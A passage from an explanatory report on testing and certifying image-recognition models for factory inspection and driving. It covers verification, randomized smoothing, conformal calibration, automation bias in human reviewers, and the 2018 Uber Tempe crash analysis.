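In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, tried to certify networks against much larger camera movements. They considered flat scenes, where an exact geometric formula links the camera's position to every pixel. They calculated each pixel's upper and lower limits over a range of positions and passed these to a verifier. On a network that detects for pilots whether a runway is visible, they could certify only 16% of test images when the camera moved by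 up to 10 centimetres, and 1% when it turned by up to one degree.

Nobody had trained that network to withstand camera movement, so a better one may be possible. The certified share also shrinks quickly as the range of camera movement grows. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it was 76% when the camera could turn sideways by one degree, 25% at five degrees and zero at ten. The method could suit a factory that inspects labels, circuit boards or sheet metal, but not one that inspects gears, because a moving camera reveals surfaces that the original photograph did not show.

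Dividing a wide range into narrow ones helps, but the guarantee covers the whole range only if every piece is proved. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) split a rotation of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 pieces. The verifier proved 82% of the pieces, but all 200 for only 15% of the images.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing does not require any analysis of the network's neurons, so it works for models far too large to verify. A program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the model on all of them and outputs the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get the winning answer, no change smaller than

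R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies; for p = 0.9 it is 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a round cloud centred on the photograph. Suppose a straight boundary separates the images that the model rejects from those it passes, and 90% of the cloud lies on the reject side. The centre is then 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. If the photograph moves by less than that, the cloud moves with it, but more than half the cloud stays on the reject side and the vote does not change. A straight boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee also holds for the curved boundaries of real models.

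With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32, which covers a change of about 82 grey levels out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel. But a 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 values, and changing all of them by d produces a total change of size d × √150,528, or about 388d. The guarantee therefore covers a uniform brightness change of only 0.32/388, or about a fifth of a grey level. When a lamp dims by 20%, a mid-grey pixel loses 26 levels, which is more than a hundred times as much.

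Using more copies hardly helps. Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from the copies it tries. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the zero-failure rule gives a p of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R rises to 0.69. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, R is 1.0, which still covers a uniform brightness change of less than one grey level.

Raising σ increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to read. Even a σ of 0.25 adds noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, which could easily hide a hairline crack. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original model, so the factory has to run the vote in production. The vial machine, which scores 60 patches in half a second, would have to score 60,000 if the vote used 1,000 copies of each.

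### Random brightness instead of random pixels

Researchers found that they could randomise the brightness of the whole image instead of individual pixels. The program makes each copy brighter or darker by adding one random number to all its pixels, then takes a vote as before. By the same formula, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and p = 0.9, the vote withstands any uniform brightness shift of up to 0.38, or 98 grey levels.

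This works because brightness shifts add up. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3, provided no pixel reaches pure black or white. *TSS* (2020) calls such changes resolvable and includes Gaussian blur among them. Rotations do not add up exactly, because each one requires the program to estimate values between the original pixels. Two small rotations therefore produce a slightly different picture from one large rotation, and a valid guarantee has to allow for the difference.

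The certified ranges are wide enough to matter in a factory. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports that 69% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against brightness shifts of up to 0.4 (102 grey levels) in either direction. For a range of blurs, the figure was 59%. It fell to 20% when the image could move by three pixels and change in contrast, brightness and blur at the same time, even though the permitted brightness shift was only a quarter as large. This is a serious limitation because a vibrating camera with a dusty lens and an ageing lamp changes all of these together.

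Certification also depends on the type of blur. *GSmooth* (2022) obtained the first certificates of this kind for defocus and rotational blur, but certified fewer images than for Gaussian blur. An inspection camera that slips out of focus produces defocus blur, so a certificate for Gaussian blur may not cover it. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certified half the images in a simplified version of the ImageNet photo collection against rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. These rotations of a flat picture are easier to handle than the camera movements that Durand and colleagues studied.

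### Setting a threshold that limits misses

Conformal calibration gives a miss rate, which a factory needs to calculate its costs and which neither of the methods above provides. It requires only the model's scores and a set of defective parts not used in training.

Suppose the invented line has 99 such parts. An engineer sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest, so that the system reports any part that scores at least this much. If the next defective part comes from the same process, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system misses it only if it lands in the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. In general, with n defective parts and a threshold at the k-th lowest score,

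chance of a miss ≤ k / (n + 1)

A bound of 0.1% requires at least 999 defective parts, because with fewer, even the lowest score is too high. The invented line takes ten working days to produce that many. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and works for any model, however large.

The bound applies to the average miss rate across many factories that follow the same procedure, so an individual factory can exceed it. With 99 parts and the fifth-lowest score, about 44% of factories would have a miss rate above 5%, and about one in ten would exceed 8%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that a particular system misses no more than 5% needs to use the second-lowest score instead. For a 0.1% miss rate, 999 parts are enough for the average guarantee, but 95% confidence in a particular system requires 2,995, the same number as under the zero-failure rule.

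Conformal calibration can meet any target for catching defects by lowering the threshold, so a factory with a poor model gets a valid guarantee but rejects a large number of sound parts. PatchCore had to reject most of the sound parts in Baitieva and colleagues' production images to catch nearly all the defects. Conformal calibration would not have changed that, because it chooses a threshold and does not change the model.

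The bound applies to the average miss rate, so a system can meet it and still miss every flaw of one type. The engineer can calibrate separately for each type, but a 5% bound then requires at least 19 examples of each. With the 13 chipped parts at Los Alamos, the lowest possible bound would be 1/14, or about 7%.

The most important assumption is that future defects resemble those in the calibration parts. On the invented line, a system calibrated in good light to miss 5% of defects would miss 20% after the lighting change, and the calculation would not reveal the increase. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), which applies the method to cracks, pores and folds in metal, states that its guarantees hold under arbitrary data distributions. This means that the scores may follow any pattern, provided the pattern does not change after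 calibration. The paper also tries to control the share of reported defects that are false, because a guaranteed detection rate does not limit false alarms.

Conformal methods can also give guarantees about an object's location. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) adds a fixed or proportional margin to the box that a detector draws around a runway. It uses calibration images to find how wide the margin must be for the boxes to contain the runway at a chosen rate. A weak detector needs a wide margin, which makes the boxes less useful for guiding a landing.

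### Do certificates cover the right changes?

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the use of certificates, which are proofs that a model withstands small pixel changes. Distances called ℓp norms measure the size of these changes. The paper argues that withstanding them is a minimal requirement for any model used where security matters. It also argues that proofs can end the cycle in which one team publishes a defence and another soon breaks it, since a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It questions whether certified models must always be less accurate, though the certified networks in the 2026 contest still lost a lot of accuracy.

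Proofs are also easier to repeat after each update to a model. An engineer can rerun the verifier overnight on the same photographs, whereas a new test of the miss rate can require thousands of new defective parts. However, reusing the same photographs weakens the evidence, as reusing test specimens does.

The main objection to pixel certificates is that they cover the wrong changes. Durand and colleagues argue that they cover only a narrow range of the ways a photograph can change, and that enlarging the certified region does not solve the problem. A region large enough to contain every view from a moving camera also contains a vast number of images that no camera would take, and a network that handles all the real views may fail on some of the others.

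Suppose a camera on an inspection line photographs a metal part with a scratch 40 grey levels darker than the metal around it. To cover a dimmer lamp, an engineer wants a certificate that the model's verdict will stay the same if each pixel changes by up to 26 levels. But brightening the scratch by 20 levels and darkening the metal by 20 makes the scratch disappear. The permitted changes can therefore turn the image of a scratched part into that of a flawless one, so a model that rejects the scratched part could be certified only if it also rejected the flawless one. More computing power would not help, because the problem is in the certificate the engineer asked for.

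A certificate for brightness or rotation avoids this problem, because dimming the whole picture by a fifth leaves the scratch darker than the metal. A factory therefore has good reason to prefer such certificates when it has a formula for the change it is worried about. Often there is no formula, as with the grain of a new supplier's alloy or the smear a cleaning cloth leaves on a lens, so engineers still have to photograph those changes and count the model's errors.

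Both kinds of certificate also apply only to photographs that already exist. Each new part produces a new photograph with its own region, and proving that region stable could take minutes or hours, while the vial machine has half a second. In practice, a factory can prove stability for a sample of photographs and use the results to estimate the share of future photographs that would be stable. This estimate is statistical and makes the usual assumption that future parts resemble the sample.

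## Does a person who checks the model's output catch its errors?

Many factories and hospitals rely on a person to catch the errors that remain after testing and proofs. In experiments, people catch some of these errors, but they also overrule correct answers and look less carefully at images in which the model has found nothing, so a reviewer can make a system worse.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

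The best factory evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, which describes an experiment at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Each of 48 workers judged the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They had up to 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per image. Every worker saw the model's quality score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of suspicious areas.

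The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives equal weight to sound and defective boards. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Balanced accuracy | Defective boards caught | Sound boards passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 95.2% |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Model alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | 98.3% |

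Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone, mainly because they rejected some of its correct answers, not because they trusted it blindly. They overruled 86.4% of the model's wrong answers but also 6.5% of its right ones. The model's figures imply that it made five mistakes on the 200 images, two misses and three false alarms. A typical worker therefore corrected about four mistakes and added about 13 new ones.

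Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the wrong answers and 1.4% of the right ones, so they corrected nearly all of the model's five mistakes and added about three. They were no slower, at about five seconds per image, and 73.1% of them beat the model. However, the rates for overruling wrong answers are based on only a few images because the model made so few errors.

Even the workers with heatmaps caught no more defects overall than the model did. They found nearly all the defective boards it had missed, but they must have passed about as many defective boards that it had flagged. They outperformed the model almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms.

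On the invented line, errors at these rates would cost about €11,400 per 10,000 parts with the bare score, €3,700 with the heatmap and €4,400 with the model alone. A person with a heatmap would save about €700 compared with full automation, but would spend nearly 14 hours looking at parts. The check therefore saves money only if inspectors cost less than about €50 an hour and do as well when 1% of parts are defective as they did at Siemens, where 14% were. The experiment had no group that worked without the model, so we can't tell whether inspectors did better with the bare score than they would have done without it.

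The researchers repeated the comparison with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. The heatmap raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the model alone. Both groups, with and without the heatmap, found 90.4% of the cases with lesions, while the model found 71.4%, so the heatmap helped only by reducing false alarms. Radiologists who saw it accepted more of the model's right answers (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). In the factory, the heatmap helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but here it seems to have made them more likely to agree with the model whether or not it was right. One likely reason is that a missing component is easier to verify than a faint shadow on a lung once the heatmap marks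 the spot.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

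| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably don't carry over to a real clinic, because the researchers invented the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long. It isn't clear which way this biases the result, since frequent errors might make radiologists more cautious, while they might trust a system too much if it is nearly always right. The table compares ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without advice.

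Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did measure that baseline. Their radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first without advice and then with "normal" or "abnormal" labels that the researchers had made up. The researchers labelled four X-rays with lung cancer "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these without the labels and 33.0% with them. For eight X-rays without cancer that the researchers labelled "abnormal", the rate at which the radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up scans rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. The study is a small pilot. Five radiologists remained after the researchers excluded one who had guessed its purpose, so the figures for missed cancers come from only 20 readings per condition.

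A newer experiment used a real commercial product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second with AI (0.44 against 0.47). On the invented line, an inspector who behaved like these readers would catch about two of the model's five misses when working with the model, and three or four when working without it.

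The AI's false alarms did not do the same harm. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. This conflicts with the result from Bernstein and colleagues, perhaps because a single verdict of "abnormal" is harder to dismiss than one of several marks with a low score. Experience may matter too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Experience seems to protect readers better against a false mark than against a missing one, since they can inspect a false mark and reject it, but a missing mark gives them no particular place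 to look.

AI advice may help and harm through the same change in how people search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately, and that they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer, but radiologists can miss a cancer that lies elsewhere in the breast.

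Whether advice helps on balance depends on how often the model is right. Let s be the share of defects that the model marks, g the gain in a person's detection rate on those, and l the loss on the ones it leaves unmarked. Advice then raises the overall detection rate if

s × g > (1 − s) × l

Suppose l is 32 percentage points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, and g is 5 points (an invented figure). The model's advice then does more good than harm only if the model marks more than 86% of defects. The model on the invented line marks 95% in good light, so its advice would help. In bad light it marks 80%, so its advice would do more harm than good, and inspectors could not notice the change because the screen would look the same.

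An engineer should therefore set the threshold for an advisory model fairly low, because the model's failure to mark a defect makes the person less likely to find it, while experienced people can often dismiss a false mark. But a lower threshold produces more marks, which take longer to check. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading time in the British experiment rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

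### A screening programme that uses AI to assign readers

The strongest evidence for human review with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, and the radiologists could see where the AI suspected cancer.

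The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. They are screening's closest equivalent to a defective part that a customer returns.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
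| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from a review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), which also reports that the AI group required 44% less reading work. Reading work would fall by roughly that much if about one mammogram in eight still went to two readers and the rest went to one.

The trial shows that AI support was not much worse on interval cancers, but it does not prove that AI support was better. The team had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within that limit. Sensitivity was higher, but it is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely fall. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet interval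 cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

MASAI is consistent with the experiments on wrong advice. Those experiments deliberately included many AI errors to see how people respond, whereas the trial measured results across all mammograms in a normal screening population, where the AI is usually right. Swedish radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the AI left them unmarked, but if so, better detection in other cases made up for it.

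The way the programme divided the work probably also helped. At Siemens, the model and the worker answered the same question about every board, and the worker had to guess which of them was right. In MASAI, the model's score also determined how much human attention each mammogram received, and a score can be useful for this even if the model's verdict on a single image is unreliable. Mammograms with low scores received less scrutiny, but a person still read every one. Cancer was more common among the mammograms the second radiologist read, and people are better at finding cancers when they are more common. However, the trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of assigning readers from that of the marks on the images.

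### Why people miss rare defects

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are rarer still in North American breast screening, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

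Psychologists explain this with a model in which each image gives the inspector some amount of evidence for a defect, and the inspector reports a defect if the evidence exceeds a limit. Suppose that the evidence from sound parts follows a bell curve centred on 0, the evidence from defective parts follows one centred on 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 3 between the curves describes how well the inspector can tell sound parts from defective ones. With the limit at 1.5, the inspector misses 6.7% of defective parts and wrongly rejects 6.7% of sound ones. If the inspector can tell the parts apart equally well but raises the limit to 2.5, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 0.6%. That is almost exactly the increase in misses that Wolfe and colleagues found.

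Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, checked this explanation against 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rarer, people raised their limit a lot, by 1.8 times the standard deviation between individuals, while their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change. The shift was not reliably smaller in professional radiologists and airport screeners than in untrained volunteers. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests the average is somewhat too high. Few studies used targets rarer than 1%.

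Raising the limit when defects are rare can be reasonable because it avoids many false alarms, but it is a mistake to ignore what a miss costs. If a miss costs €500 and a false alarm costs €5, a limit of 1.5 is close to the cheapest choice for the invented line, with errors costing about €6,600 per 10,000 parts. At a limit of 2.5, they cost about €15,700. An inspector who hears complaints about every false reject but rarely learns of a miss has good reason to move towards the more expensive limit.

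People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. If they are right, telling inspectors to be less cautious about reporting defects will only partly help.

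Sánchez notes that vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens, also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a radiologist can look at an X-ray for as long as necessary. An inspector beside a moving belt is between these two cases, and a person supervising a moving machine is closer to the classic experiments. None of the search experiments described here measured how quickly an inspector's detection rate falls over an eight-hour shift, so a factory would have to measure that itself.

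A good model makes this problem worse for anyone who has to find the defects it misses. On the invented line, 1% of all parts are defective, but only 0.05% of the parts the model passes are (5 of 9,707). An inspector who checks the passed parts at five seconds each would find a defective one about every 2.7 hours. If the model missed only one part, that would rise to about 13.5 hours. Checking the rejected parts is far easier, since about a third of them are defective, but it only corrects false alarms.

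### Do people and models do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, as at Siemens.

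When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same research group show this pattern, with the AI equally accurate in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

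Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when the AI is wrong if they are good at the task themselves, but not if they do little better than guessing. If so, a factory that installs a model because it is more accurate than its inspectors should not expect those inspectors to improve the model's decisions by reviewing them all. But an inspector who is less accurate overall may still be better than the model at spotting one kind of defect.

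*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the Swedish trial. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only a small part of their work. The evidence about inspection is also indirect, because the analysis left out simple classifiers and included many tasks that don't involve images.

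Neither analysis rules out good combinations, and the experiments may have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 had any condition in which participants found out whether their answers were right. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), although that estimate is uncertain and comes from only 24 of the 370 comparisons. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

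Feedback has a drawback when defects are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report a target when they were told the right answer after every image, probably because nearly every answer was "nothing there". A factory could instead use separate training sessions with many defects to teach inspectors where the model fails.

### Heatmaps and judging first

Heatmaps worked well at Siemens, and simple boxes may help too. When Bernstein and colleagues drew a box around each region that the supposed AI labelled suspicious, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that it had wrongly labelled normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. Those cancers had no boxes themselves, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on images labelled normal. However, the session with boxes always came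 last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on average, while *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The Siemens result is therefore encouraging for circuit boards but cannot be assumed to hold for other tasks. A heatmap also reveals little about a defect the model did not react to. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the model reacted but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

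Pesapane also advises radiologists to form their own judgement before they open the AI's output. This should prevent the AI from narrowing their first search, but Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* that people can still abandon a correct judgement afterwards. They asked 94 radiographers and students to judge X-rays of arms and hands, then showed them a heatmap, and finally the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The AI got only 12 of the 21 examinations right. Its feedback generally made people more accurate, but not when it was wrong, and not when students looked at images that did contain an injury. Everyone judged first, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done worse if they had seen the AI's feedback from the start.

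People can have good or bad reasons for changing their first judgement after seeing an AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. They changed a rating about as often because the AI's output revealed something they had overlooked as because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

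Judging first may take longer, because the person has to search the whole image without the AI's marks. Its most reliable benefit may be the record it leaves. If inspectors enter their first verdict before seeing the model's, the factory can count how often each was right when they disagreed. It can then tell whether its inspectors improve on the model, which the Siemens workers given only a score by the model did not.

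Keeping a record of the AI's result can affect what people decide. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. On X-rays where the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists ordered unnecessary scans 86.0% of the time when they were told the result would be kept and 80.5% when told it would not. People who expect to have to justify disagreeing with the model have a reason to agree with it, which matters wherever the law makes a person responsible for overseeing the model.

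### Planting test defects

Inspectors miss defects partly because defects are rare, so a factory can plant known ones to make them more common. Airports already do this with X-ray machines that sometimes add an image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, then display a message afterwards that it was a test.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who searched for letters hidden among similar shapes. In one experiment, each of two target letters appeared in 10% of ordinary images. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra images with known targets, detection in the ordinary images rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms. Eye-tracking showed that people looked sooner at items that resembled the known targets, but did not look at more items before giving up.

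The benefit was therefore narrow. In another version of the experiment, all the planted targets were of one kind, and people got no better at finding the other kind, so planting scratches will probably do little to help an inspector notice a void. The most useful defects to plant are the kinds the model tends to miss, but a factory may not know what those are until some have reached customers.

Other remedies have a poor record. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them which areas they had not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven changes Wolfe and colleagues tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. At the invented line's prices, the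 bursts are worth using if each extra defect found brings fewer than 100 extra false alarms. In a simulated breast screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Planting defects takes little time, however. If an inspector checks the 9,707 parts that the model passes on the invented line, planting 100 defects would raise the share of defective parts from 0.05% to about 1.1% and add about eight minutes of work. The factory could also use the planted defects to measure the inspector's performance. An inspector who finds 70 of the 100 has a detection rate of about 70%, give or take nine points, and the factory can compare the rates at the start and end of a shift. Planted images are safer than planted parts, because a defective part that the inspector misses will ship unless someone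 has marked it and removes it later.

These checks test only the inspector, so the factory has to test the model separately. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a decline in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

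## What happens when the model fails while a machine is moving?

If the model in a car fails to detect a person in the road, the car reaches that person within seconds, before anyone can review the model's output. The same applies to a driverless truck in a mine or a robot arm beside an assembly worker. These machines also need time to stop, so detecting a person too late can be as bad as not detecting them at all. By contrast, a cracked part that gets past an inspection station usually waits in a box for hours or days, and someone may still find the crack.

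### How long is there to react?

Suppose a car is travelling at 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second, on a dry road where it can brake at 9 m/s². If an obstacle comes into view d metres ahead, the time left before the brakes have to come on is

t = d / v − v / (2a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At this speed, v / (2a) is 1.1 seconds. An obstacle 40 metres away therefore leaves 0.9 seconds to react, one at 60 metres leaves 2.0 and one at 100 metres leaves 4.0. A loaded truck that can brake at only 5 m/s² has 1.1 seconds at 60 metres.

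Software can respond in a few tenths of a second, but people who have been letting the car drive take longer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. At 44 mph, a driver who takes that long needs the alert 75 metres before the obstacle. The slowest drivers matter more than the average one. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds. An urgent alarm would presumably have shortened the longest times, but at that speed a driver who takes 10 seconds needs the alert about 220 metres before the obstacle.

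Software can also have too little time to react. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. If a child appears 10 metres ahead, a car that brakes as hard as the one above has 0.6 seconds to react at 20 mph and none at 30 mph. No model can detect a child who is still hidden, so the car has to slow down before anyone appears.

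### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried radar, 11 cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to the NTSB's official accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop, but the software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

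| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
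| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been and treated her as a new object. If a classification lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software predicted that anything classified as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, however she was classified. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered people doing so.

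The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The software was meant to check the hazard during the delay while the operator took over, but it did not alert her. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

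Removing the delay would have helped little by itself. The software could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, up to a limit of 7 m/s², so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. Even if it had started at once, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Braking immediately at the car's full force would have stopped it in about 21 metres, and about 22 remained. By repeatedly discarding her tracking history over the preceding four seconds, the software had lost most of its chance to avoid the crash.

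The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run at once.

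The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. On the same drive, she had taken control three seconds after an alert, so she could react quickly when prompted.

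The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's weak supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The cars had cameras pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The recordings would have shown that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

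### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

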